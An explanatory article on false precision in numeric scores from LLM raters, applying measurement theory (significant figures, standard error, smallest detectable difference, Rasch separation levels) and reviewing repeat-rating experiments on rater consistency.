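# False precision in numeric scores from language model raters

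## What a language model's score is and what its digits claim

False precision is the practice of stating a number with more digits than the measurement behind it supports. It is an old problem in science and accounting, and it now also appears in scores from language models. An LLM rater, which much of the literature calls an "LLM judge", is a language model instructed to score an item, such as a chatbot's answer, the transcript of a safety audit, a school essay or a research proposal. LLM raters are attractive mostly because they scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers can use them to evaluate large sets of outputs without human annotators and get a written rationale with each score. But a rater also produces whatever format the prompt requests, so a prompt that asks for two decimals will get them whether or not anything about the item separates a 7.43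 from a 7.44.

### From prompt to number

A rating prompt contains the item, instructions on what to assess, and a scale. A fairly typical one appears in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). It describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) with a one-line question for each, and calls for a single whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. It doesn't describe a 74 or a 75, so the model has to supply any difference between them.

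A rubric is a set of written instructions on what to assess and how to score it. Fuller rubrics close some of this gap by describing the levels as well as the criteria. The exam grader in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), for example, assigns points against defined criteria and levels, on questions that carry official point values. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compare rating with a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question whose options are the possible scores. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which helps when the model may be unable to check the facts without one.

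The model then does what it does with any text, which is to predict the next token (a word, part of a word, or a piece of a number). At the point where the score belongs, it computes a raw value $z_k$ for every possible token $k$, and a standard formula converts these values into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a rater on a 1–10 scale gives 10% to "6", 50% to "7", 35% to "8" and 5% to "9". At temperature 0.5, the share of "7" rises to 65%. At temperature 2, it falls to 38% and the share of "9" rises to 12%.

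A single score still has to be chosen from these probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) report in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that most earlier work either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer number called the expected score. With random draws at temperature 1, the rater above would give the same score on two separate runs only 38.5% of the time. The usual remedy is to set the temperature to 0. The formula cannot divide by zero, so software takes the most likely token instead, and in principle every run then returns 7.

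That stability is partly cosmetic, because "8" still has a 35% probability that the output no longer shows. A second rater with 51% on "7" and 49% on "8" would also print 7 every time, but a small change to the prompt could make it print 8.

Many prompts have the model reason in writing before it gives the score, and reasoning models do so by default. By the time the model reaches the score, it has followed one line of argument, and the probabilities for the final number cluster around one value. Wang and colleagues call this sharpening. A narrow spread is little evidence that the judgement is stable, because another run might have followed a different argument and clustered around a different number.

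Users of recent models often cannot see any of this directly. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, though one participant still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that no longer have any effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Users of such a model can see the spread only by repeating the same request and comparing the results.

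### One item, two items, many items

A number that a rater gives to one item on its own is a pointwise score. In a pairwise comparison the rater sees two items together and chooses the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise case as a function from an instruction $i$ and two responses $r_m$ and $r_n$ to a single label:

$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n) \mapsto s, \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

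When a rater only picks the better of two texts, its output contains no digits. Digits appear only when someone counts the wins over many comparisons and reports a percentage. Other formats fall between picking a winner and scoring a single text. Some prompts allow a tie, and Wang and colleagues also study a format in which the rater sees both texts and gives each a number, so each score may depend on the other text.

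Pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences for training, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains, while pointwise scoring matters when someone needs an absolute mark, as in rubric-based grading or feedback to students. False precision is mainly a problem with pointwise scoring, because a pairwise rater may choose the worse of two proposals but doesn't give either one a numeric score.

How many digits a score can justify also depends on whether it describes one item or many. A leaderboard entry of 7.43 may be the mean of 500 separate scores. Run-to-run errors raise some of those scores and lower others, so they partly cancel, and the mean can justify more digits than any single score. That doesn't justify printing two decimals beside each of the 500 answers. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the scores share. If the rater scores everything half a point too high, the mean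 is also half a point too high, however many items it includes.

### What a significant figure claims

*Measurement Uncertainty, Accuracy, and Precision*, a chemistry textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, explains significant figures with a quarter-dollar coin weighed at 6.72 g on an electronic balance. The 6 and the 7 are certain, but the 2 is an estimate, and the coin's mass is probably between 6.71 and 6.73 g. A more sensitive balance might read 6.723 g, which would justify a fourth digit. The significant figures are all the digits up to and including the first uncertain one. Further digits are pointless, because nobody can sensibly estimate hundredths when the tenths are already in doubt.

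A person who reports 6.72 g is claiming that a proper repeat of the measurement would give the same leading digits, with the last digit changing by about one. A proposal's score of 7.43 out of 10, read the same way, implies that a proper repeat would fall between 7.42 and 7.44.

Professional laboratories are slightly less strict about the last digits because they print the uncertainty alongside the result. NIST, the US standards agency, instructs laboratories in *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019) to round the uncertainty to two significant figures and then round the result to the same decimal place. A computed correction of 1.3578 mg with an uncertainty of 0.5775 mg becomes 1.36 ± 0.58 mg, so readers can see that the digits after the decimal point are uncertain. A bare 7.43 has no stated uncertainty, which leaves readers little choice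 but to use the textbook convention.

Arithmetic often adds digits that the inputs don't support. In UCF's example, multiplying the three sides of a bathtub gives 202.09459 litres on a calculator, but the measurements only justify 202. Similarly, if a rater gives a proposal 7 for clarity, 8 for novelty and 7 for feasibility, the average prints as 7.33, even though each score was a whole number.

Whole-number scores can mislead in a different way, because they look like exact counts. A score on a checklist of ten yes-or-no criteria really is a count, but each "yes" is a judgement that might come out as "no" on another run, so the total is as uncertain as the judgements in it.

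### Three faults in a score of 7.43

Suppose a funder's LLM rater gives a research proposal 7.43 out of 10. The score's resolution, repeatability or accuracy can be poor, and fixing one of these doesn't fix the others.

Resolution is the smallest step a scale allows, which here appears to be 0.01. But the funder may have run the rater seven times on a whole-number scale and averaged the marks. Seven marks that add up to 52 give 52/7, or 7.43. The nearest possible averages are 7.29 and 7.57, so no proposal could have scored 7.44, and the final digit comes only from the division. UNC Charlotte's *Resolution*, a glossary entry, separates nominal resolution, the smallest increment a machine reports or lets the user select, from actual resolution, the smallest it can physically achieve. Its example is a machine that accepts commands in steps of 1 micrometre but has encoders that can only distinguish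 steps of 2.5. The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), uses a definition closer to the second. It defines *resolution* as the smallest change in the thing measured that perceptibly changes the reading, and noise can limit it.

Suppose instead that the rater wrote "7.43" itself, and that four more runs on the same proposal give 7.10, 7.85, 6.92 and 7.60. The scale has plenty of resolution, but the score lacks repeatability, the closeness of agreement between scores when the same rater scores the same item again under the same prompt. The first decimal digit differs in all five runs. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. For an LLM rater, that means using the same model version,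 prompt and settings, and repeating the runs within hours or days.

In a third version of the story, all five runs return 7.43. But the proposal's main experiment would test a model on data it was trained on, which makes the result worthless, and specialists who noticed this would give the proposal a 3. The score is repeatable but more than four points too high. It is therefore inaccurate in JCGM's sense, which defines *measurement accuracy* as closeness to a true value. More runs will not help, because even the average of endless repeats can miss the reference value. JCGM calls the closeness of that average to the reference value *measurement trueness*. UCF gives the physical example of a machine that fills cough-syrup bottles to within a few tenths of a millilitre of one another but leaves every bottle more than 10 mL short.

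People confuse these last two properties often enough that JCGM's definition of *measurement precision* includes a note about it. The confusion does more harm with proposals than with cough syrup. Anyone with a measuring cylinder can check a bottle against its target of 296 mL, but a proposal has no such reference value. The usual substitute is a panel of human experts, who disagree among themselves, or the project's eventual success, which is known only years later, if the project happens at all. Repeatability is therefore much easier to test than accuracy, and good repeatability can be mistaken for accuracy.

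### What can make a digit meaningless

A digit in a score should stay the same when the rating is properly repeated, but what counts as proper repetition depends on how the reader uses the score. A reader who only wants to know what the same model would output for the same prompt tomorrow can hold everything fixed and run it again. Only noise between runs can then change the score, and if the tenths change from run to run, the hundredths carry no information.

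A funder, like most readers, takes a score of 7.43 to be a fact about the proposal, which does not change when somebody rewrites the prompt. But whoever wrote the prompt made arbitrary choices, such as the order of the criteria, the phrase "expert evaluator", and a scale of 1–10 where 0–100 would also have worked. If equally reasonable choices would have produced a 7.9, the digits after the decimal point reflect the prompt rather than the proposal. The choice of model can also change the score. Another company's model may be harsher on every proposal or may disagree about this one in particular, and so may the next version of the same model. In measurement science, consistency under such changes, including different operators and measuring systems, is a separate and tougher test than repeatability. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed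 and which did not.

Clumping is harder to notice because clumped scores can still be perfectly repeatable. On a 0–100 scale, a rater may use only the multiples of five, which are 21 of the 101 available values. Two proposals of visibly different quality can then both receive an 85 on every run, while a trivial edit can raise a third from 80 to 85. Detecting clumping requires looking at the scores of many items together and counting the distinct values.

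These problems matter more for differences between scores than for single scores, since people mostly use scores to choose between things. A funder with money for one project might have two proposals, scored 7.43 and 7.38. Subtracting one score from the other assumes that a point means the same amount of quality everywhere on the scale, which may not be true. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) recognises ordinal properties, which have a meaningful order but no defined differences or ratios, and ratings of quality may well be of this kind. Even if the funder grants the assumption, the effects of noise, wording, choice of model and clumping might each be larger than the gap of 0.05. The funder therefore needs to know how large a difference must be before acting on it.

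## Measurement theory: how error limits the number of digits

The funder's two proposals scored 7.43 and 7.38, or 74.3 and 73.8 on a 0–100 scale. Whether that half-point gap is meaningful depends on the size of the error in each score. Psychologists and exam boards have worked on this problem since the early twentieth century, and most of their tools also apply to LLM raters, but the assumption that every repeat of a test brings a new error fits LLM raters poorly.

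### The parts of a score

Classical test theory, the oldest of these tools, splits an observed score into a true score and a random error. The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, so the mean of many repeats approaches the true score. *Position* (2025) argues that nearly all current AI evaluations assume this model without stating it, because they average correct answers over questions.

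For an LLM rater, the error needs a finer split. The score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on run $r$ is

$$x_{ijr} = q_i + s_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_i$ is the item's true quality, which for a proposal could be the average score from a large expert panel. The severity $s_j$ is how far the rater consistently scores above or below $q_i$, so a rater that marks everything three points too low has a severity of −3.

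The rater-item interaction $g_{ij}$ is the rater's stable disagreement about one item, after removing severity. If a rater gives extra credit for long literature reviews, a proposal with a long review gains a few points on every run. The last term, $e_{ijr}$, is run noise, which is whatever changes when the same rater scores the same item again under the same prompt. It averages to zero over many runs. In this notation, a reworded prompt counts as a new rater with its own severity and interactions.

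In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were known. The model's scores were too high by an average of 0.46 points out of ten, which is a severity error. Three of the 13 scored questions accounted for 46 of the 85 wrong verdicts. This clustering looks like interaction, but the model scored each answer only once, so Zhu could not separate stable errors from random variation between runs.

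### The smallest detectable difference

When one rater scores proposals A and B, the gap between the scores is

$$x_A - x_B = (q_A - q_B) + (g_A - g_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Severity cancels out when the two scores are compared because it is the same in both. It affects the comparison if different raters score the two proposals, or if the funder compares a score with a fixed pass mark.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the standard deviation of the error in one score. If interaction has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$, run noise has one of $\sigma_e$, and the two are independent, their variances add. Averaging $n$ runs divides the noise variance by $n$ and leaves the interaction alone:

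$$\text{SEM} = \sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

A gap between two scores contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. A normally distributed error lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero only 5% of the time. The smallest detectable difference, the gap that error alone would exceed in only 5% of cases, is therefore

$$\text{SDD} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM} \approx 2.77 \times \text{SEM}$$

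Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, derive the same 2.77 for the results of two people on a test.

Suppose the funder's rater has run noise with a standard deviation of 4 points and no interaction. The SDD is then about 11 points, so two equally good proposals will score more than 11 points apart one time in twenty. If A is truly 5 points better than B, the observed gap has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.7, and B scores higher than A 19% of the time. Averaging sixteen runs per proposal would nearly eliminate these reversals.

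Adding an interaction with a standard deviation of 5 raises the SDD to about 18 points for one run. Averaging 16 runs lowers it to about 14, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 13.9.

| Errors, in points on a 0–100 scale | SEM | Smallest detectable difference | Chance of reversing a true 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 4, one run | 4.0 | 11.1 | 19% |
| Noise 4, mean of 16 runs | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.02% |
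| Noise 4 and interaction 5, one run | 6.4 | 17.7 | 29% |
| Noise 4 and interaction 5, mean of 16 runs | 5.1 | 14.1 | 24% |
| Noise 4 and interaction 5, four different raters, one run each | 3.2 | 8.9 | 13% |

The 24% in the fourth row reflects a different kind of error from the 19% in the first. With noise alone, if one run puts the worse proposal first, another run may correct the order. With interaction, the rater will put the worse proposal first almost every time for some pairs, and its consistency will look like good evidence to the funder.

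Using several raters helps because their interactions can cancel out. In this example, four calls to four different models do better than 16 calls to one. The calculation assumes that the models' disagreements are independent, which is optimistic for models with similar training data. Winsteps' *Reliability*, a help page for software that analyses ratings, says that raters who act as "scoring machines" rather than independent experts inflate the reliability estimate, as if somebody ran the same multiple-choice sheets through a scanner twice and claimed the test had twice as many questions. Running one LLM rater repeatedly is close to rescanning the same sheets.

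The funder can still choose between two proposals whose scores differ by less than the SDD. The 5% threshold guards against declaring a difference where none exists, and a funder who has to pick one may as well pick the higher score. But the half-point lead is weak evidence. With an SEM of 6.4 and no prior reason to expect large or small gaps, the proposal in front has about a 52% chance of being better, so almost any other relevant consideration, such as cost, should outweigh the lead.

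### From a reliability coefficient to a number of levels

Many studies report a reliability coefficient $R$ and no SEM. $R$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \text{SEM}^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality across the items. Anyone who also knows the standard deviation of the observed scores can recover the SEM, by multiplying that standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-R}$.

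A rule from Rasch measurement, a branch of test theory that began with the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, converts $R$ into a number of distinguishable levels. The first step, which Wright's *Reliability and Separation* (1996) sets out, is to compute the separation $G$, the ratio of true spread to error. The second step turns it into levels:

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}} = \frac{\sigma_q}{\text{SEM}}, \qquad \text{levels} = \frac{4G+1}{3}$$

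Wright and Masters take the second formula from their 1982 book, *Rating Scale Analysis*. *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* (Fisher, 1992) derives it briefly. Nearly all true values fall within a range of about four true standard deviations. Error widens the observed range, so Fisher adds one SEM. Two levels count as distinct when their centres are 3 SEM apart, a round number just above 2.77. Dividing $4\sigma_q + \text{SEM}$ by $3 \times \text{SEM}$ gives the formula.

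| Reliability $R$ | Separation $G$ | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.98 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

A coefficient of 0.90, which most people would call excellent, is enough to distinguish about four levels. Distinguishing ten levels requires an $R$ of 0.98, and distinguishing all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 would require 0.9998.

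The count is a rule of thumb, and people apply it differently. An $R$ of 0.50 gives a count of 1.7. Fisher drops the fraction to get one level, while Wright and Masters round to roughly two because the top and bottom of the range differ measurably. They also advise using plain $G$ as the count when the extreme scores look like accidents rather than exceptional performances, which gives three levels instead of four at an $R$ of 0.90.

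Suppose the true scores of the funder's proposals have a standard deviation of 12 points. If the rater scores each proposal once, with an SEM of 6.4, $R$ is 0.78 and the rater can distinguish 2.8 levels, roughly weak, middling and strong. Averaging 16 runs per proposal raises the number of levels to 3.5.

A coefficient calculated from repeated runs of the same rater would be higher, because interaction repeats from run to run and the calculation counts it as real quality. $R$ would become (144 + 25)/(144 + 25 + 16), or 0.91, and the number of levels would become 4.7. The rater does make these distinctions consistently, but some of them are unrelated to the proposals' quality. Published coefficients from repeated runs have the same limitation.

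### Why reliability depends on the items

$R$ also depends on the items, because its formula includes $\sigma_q$. If the funder discards the weak proposals and keeps a shortlist with a true standard deviation of 6, $R$ falls from 0.78 to 0.47 and the number of levels falls from 2.8 to 1.6, even though the rater is the same and its SEM is still 6.4.

*Interpreting Reliabilities*, a note on school test results, calls $R$ a "cryptic index" because it combines the spread of the sample with the error of the test. Sports scientists found the same problem with fitness measurements. *Statistical methods for assessing measurement error (reliability)* warns against inferring acceptable reliability even from a correlation above 0.9, and recommends the SEM and similar measures for comparing instruments across studies. In Rasch measurement, *Separation, Reliability and Skewed Distributions* (Wright, 2001)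 proposes using the largest number of levels that a test could identify, which doesn't depend on the sample.

KR-20, a reliability coefficient for tests made up of yes-or-no items, can badly mislead people who evaluate LLM raters. It is high when some answers satisfy most of the checklist's ten points and others satisfy few. Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.522 from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on the 180 answers for which they were usable. Somebody who read that as the model's reliability would probably reject the model. But the correct verdicts, which contain no scoring error, gave 0.523, so the low value is not evidence that the model scored the answers badly.

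Zhu then simulated a rater with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, the rate measured for Haiku, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for answers of equal underlying quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. In another pair of simulations, a rater with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451, while one with a 20% error rate had 0.457 because it rated a more varied set of answers. A fixed KR-20 cut-off for acceptable raters, such as 0.7, is therefore meaningless unless the spread in answer quality is also reported.

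Repeating the same prompt doesn't solve this. In a 20-answer pilot, Zhu's model returned identical scores on both rounds, which gives a reliability of exactly 1.000, but a deterministic rater would also get 1.000 if its scores were terrible. Zhu proposes rewording the scoring instruction several times while holding the answers and checklists fixed. In simulations of a rater with no run noise, three wordings gave an average coefficient of 0.865, so rewording can reveal errors that repetition hides. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, since coefficients from single simulated studies mostly fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

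### Rounding a score to match its error

NIST tells laboratories to give the uncertainty to two significant digits and round the result to match, a rule that follows the standard international guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). NIST applies it to an interval with roughly 95% coverage, usually plus or minus twice the standard uncertainty. For an SEM of 6.4, that interval is ±12.8, so a proposal's score of 74.31 becomes 74 ± 13, or 7.4 ± 1.3 on the ten-point scale.

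The rule allows more digits than people might expect. The error in 7.4 ± 1.3 is much larger than a tenth, so the 4 is acceptable only because readers can see the ±1.3 beside it. NIST also tells laboratories not to round intermediate values, so it is sensible to store every digit and round only for display.

Rounding adds an error of its own. On a scale with steps of size $h$, a value can lie anywhere within half a step of the printed number. If every position is equally likely, the variance of the rounding error is

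$$\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2} u^2\,du = \frac{h^2}{12}$$

and its standard deviation is $h/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29 of a step. For whole numbers on a 0–100 scale that is 0.29 points, for steps of five 1.4 points, and for steps of ten 2.9 points.

Rounding to the nearest five or ten adds little error to a noisy rater's scores. Combining variances again, rounding to the nearest five raises an SEM of 6.4 to 6.6, and rounding to the nearest ten raises it to 7.0. Rounding to the nearest twenty raises it more, to 8.6. Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008), in *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, found that combining the errors this way is still approximate but works better on average than an ISO rule that keeps only the larger of the two.

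Coarse steps share a drawback with clumped scores, because two nearly equal values on either side of a boundary get visibly different scores. An error bar avoids this problem, which rounding alone can't solve.

### When extra digits carry information

There are also good arguments for keeping digits, and the best known concerns averages. When a rater's scores vary from run to run, this noise allows the mean of many whole-number scores to reveal a value between two whole numbers. For example, the rater described earlier gives 10% probability to "6", 50% to "7", 35% to "8" and 5% to "9". Over many runs at temperature 1, its mean score approaches 7.35, which no single run could return.

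Averaging takes many runs to add reliable digits, however. One score from this rater has a standard deviation of 0.73, so a mean of seven runs has a standard error of 0.27 and even its first decimal is doubtful. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 210 runs. A second decimal would need a standard error of 0.005, which takes about 21,000 runs. These runs estimate the rater's own average score, which includes the interaction.

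At temperature 0 the same rater's mean over a thousand runs is 7.00, and the zeros carry no information. Phillips and colleagues found that when the noise has a standard deviation below about half a step, the mean of rounded readings stays biased toward the nearest step, however many readings are averaged. For example, if the underlying value is 7.4 and the noise is 0.2, the mean of whole-number scores settles at about 7.31.

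The same paper explains that manufacturers of digital calipers usually choose a display coarse enough for repeated measurements to give nearly the same reading. An extra digit would make the caliper more accurate in principle, but customers often take identical readings as a sign of quality. People can likewise trust coarse LLM scores more than they should because repeated ratings agree.

The second argument for digits comes from forecasting. Many intelligence analysts have avoided numeric probabilities, arguing that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people about 380 geopolitical questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wide bin and measured how much this worsened its Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts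 and outcomes.

Rounding to two bins raised the average error by 31%, and rounding to three raised it by 12%. Seven equal bins raised the whole group's error by only about 2%, but for the top 2% of performers, whom the project named superforecasters, error rose by 40% on average and by 10% at the median. Most of that increase was at the ends of the scale. With seven bins, the superforecasters' error rose by under 2% for forecasts near 50%, but by 86% for forecasts below 15% or above 85%.

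So coarse rounding can lose real information, and it loses the most when the judge is good. But this result does not justify reporting two decimals. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which the loss was no longer statistically detectable. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. That number depends partly on sample size, since a longer record of forecasts makes smaller losses detectable.

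For LLM raters, their method is probably more useful than their numbers. Anyone with a trusted reference can round a rater's scores to coarser and coarser steps and see when agreement with the reference starts to fall. Forecasts are easier to test this way because each question eventually resolves to yes or no.

### Means over many items

Averaging can greatly increase reliability. *Interpreting Reliabilities* reports a sub-test with a reliability of only 0.41 for individual students but 0.90 for averages over groups of 13. The calculation divides the error by $\sqrt{13}$ and seems to make the generous assumption that groups differ from one another as much as individuals do.

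Suppose two chatbots each answer 500 questions, and an LLM rater with an SEM of 6.4 scores every answer. If errors are independent across answers, the error in each mean is $6.4/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.29, and the smallest detectable difference between the two means is 0.8 points. This figure applies if only those 500 questions matter. If they are a sample from a wider range of questions, the sampling adds error. With a true standard deviation of 12 between answers and a separate random set of questions for each chatbot, the smallest detectable difference rises to 1.7 points. Giving both chatbots the same questions usually reduces it. At most one decimal place is defensible for such a mean.

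The assumption that errors are independent is the weak point. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm. The usual formula for independent errors gives 0.32 ohm, which is wrong because all ten resistors share the standard's error. Similarly, if a rater favours one chatbot's writing style by a point, that chatbot's mean score is a point too high, whether it is based on 500 answers or 50,000. This bias is larger than the 0.8 points that the independent errors allow.

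### Intervals for ranks

A rank is subject to the same errors as the scores behind it, even though it looks more robust because it has no decimals. The SDD gives a simple interval for an item's rank. The best plausible rank is one more than the number of items that score above it by more than the SDD. The worst is the total number of items minus the number that score below it by more than the SDD.

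Suppose five proposals have scores that are means of 16 runs, from a rater with noise of 4 and interaction of 5.

| Score | Rank interval, counting noise only (SDD 2.8) | Rank interval, counting noise and interaction (SDD 14.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 78 | 2 | 1–4 |
| 74 | 3 | 1–4 |
| 71 | 4 | 1–5 |
| 58 | 5 | 4–5 |

Once interaction is taken into account, the scores give little evidence about the order of the first four, though a funder who measured only run noise would consider the whole ranking settled.

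Even the wider intervals are too narrow for a whole ranking, because the 5% error rate applies to each pair separately. Fifty equally good proposals form 1,225 pairs, and about 61 of those pairs would differ by more than the SDD through error alone. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. Five proposals form ten pairs, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required gap grows from 14.1 to 20.2 points. Only the first and last proposals still have scores that far apart.

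## Experiments that repeat the same rating

Run noise is the easiest part of a score's error to measure, because anyone can send the same prompt again. The funder could estimate it in an afternoon by having the rater score each proposal ten times. Researchers have run many versions of this experiment. Some raters' scores barely agreed from one run to the next, while other raters returned the same number nearly every time.

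### From near-random to near-identical

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used 29 questions on subjects from coding to ethics, each with two answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer fifty times on a scale from 1 to 10, at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability that here treats each run as a separate rater, was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Pooling the two models, Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to variation within questions and calls it noise. That is more than the 42% and 23% implied by the two coefficients, probably because the pooled figure also includes differences between the two models, or between the two answers to a question.

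This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. A single score is therefore uncertain by ±1.2, and the smallest detectable difference between two scores is about 1.7. One 8 and one 9 from these raters are too close to tell apart, and a decimal place would add no information. The mean of all 50 runs has a standard error of 0.08, which is just about precise enough to report one decimal place.

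Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each at temperature 0.6. One of their tests used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations in which the rater picks the better of two assistants or declares a tie. They measured each model's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random. Identical runs give an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Llama 3.1 scored 0.265, a version of DeepSeek-R1 0.507, and Qwen3 0.563. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. These verdicts are choices rather than numeric scores, so the alphas don't translate into a number of levels on a scale.

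Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) got a very different result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They studied whether training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the models' completions of open-ended sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. It scored 100 of the completions three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score all three times, with an ICC of 0.977. But when GPT-4.1-mini scored the same completions, Krippendorff's alpha between the two raters was 0.627, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average.

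The separation formula from Rasch measurement converts the three ICCs into distinguishable levels:

| Rater | ICC from repeated runs | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 (Yagubyan) | 0.575 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1 (Yagubyan) | 0.774 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, temperature 0 (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 0.977 | 9.0 |

Much of the gap between two distinguishable levels and nine arises because the studies rated different items. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little difference in quality to detect. Schreiber and Goldstein balanced their sample between low, middle and high scores. If Yagubyan's raters had the same noise of 0.60 points but scored items whose true quality had a standard deviation of 3, their coefficient would be 0.96 and they would distinguish seven levels. Zhu also found, using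 simulated raters, that the result depends on how much the items vary.

### Why the results differ

Temperature strongly affects how much repeated scores vary. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which one rater scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures, with nothing else changed. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean of the five scores still tracked the known degree of sycophancy (flattery of the user) about equally well at every temperature, with a rank correlation near 0.88, so averaging five runs was enough to offset the extra noise for that purpose.

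Temperature probably also explains most of the low agreement that Haldar and Hockenmaier found. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 raters and ran repeat tests on 17 of them, with three to five runs at temperature 0. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.888 to 0.992. It was 0.954 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.265 for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0.6 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study. Temperature may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts also differed and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could.

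However, a high temperature doesn't always produce noisy scores. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on yes-or-no grading criteria at temperature 1. The models gave the same answer across runs so often that combining several runs had little benefit. Scores vary little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. A rater that gives "yes" a 99.9% probability at temperature 1 will answer "yes" almost every time.

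Consistency also depends on the criterion. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked for scores from 1 to 5 on news summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent about fluency. Qwen3's alpha rose to 0.788 on a simpler yes-or-no question about whether a summary contradicted its source.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a changed result. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the programming notebooks of 23 students five times. A student's result counted as identical only if the total for the whole assignment matched, so a change on one part was enough to make the result count as different. *ListQA* (2026) uses a benchmark that asks models for lists of facts, and it counts each answer separately.

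| Source | Rater | Temperature | Result compared | Runs | Same in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | better assistant, or tie | 3 | 61.3% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | score from 0 to 10 | 3 | 94% |
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.7 | score for one answer | 5 | 86–90% |
| *Beyond Unit Tests* | GPT-4.1 | 0 | total for an assignment | 5 | 65.2% |
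| *Beyond Unit Tests* | GPT-5 | 1 | total for an assignment | 5 | 13.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B at temperature 0.7 had an easier test than GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, so its steadier scores here don't show that it is the more consistent rater. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both models graded the same notebooks. Across repeated gradings, no student's total varied by more than 1 point with GPT-4.1, but one varied by 5 points with GPT-5. The GPT-5 models in that experiment did not accept a temperature below 1, so users of the newer model got noisier grades and could not lower the temperature to steady them.

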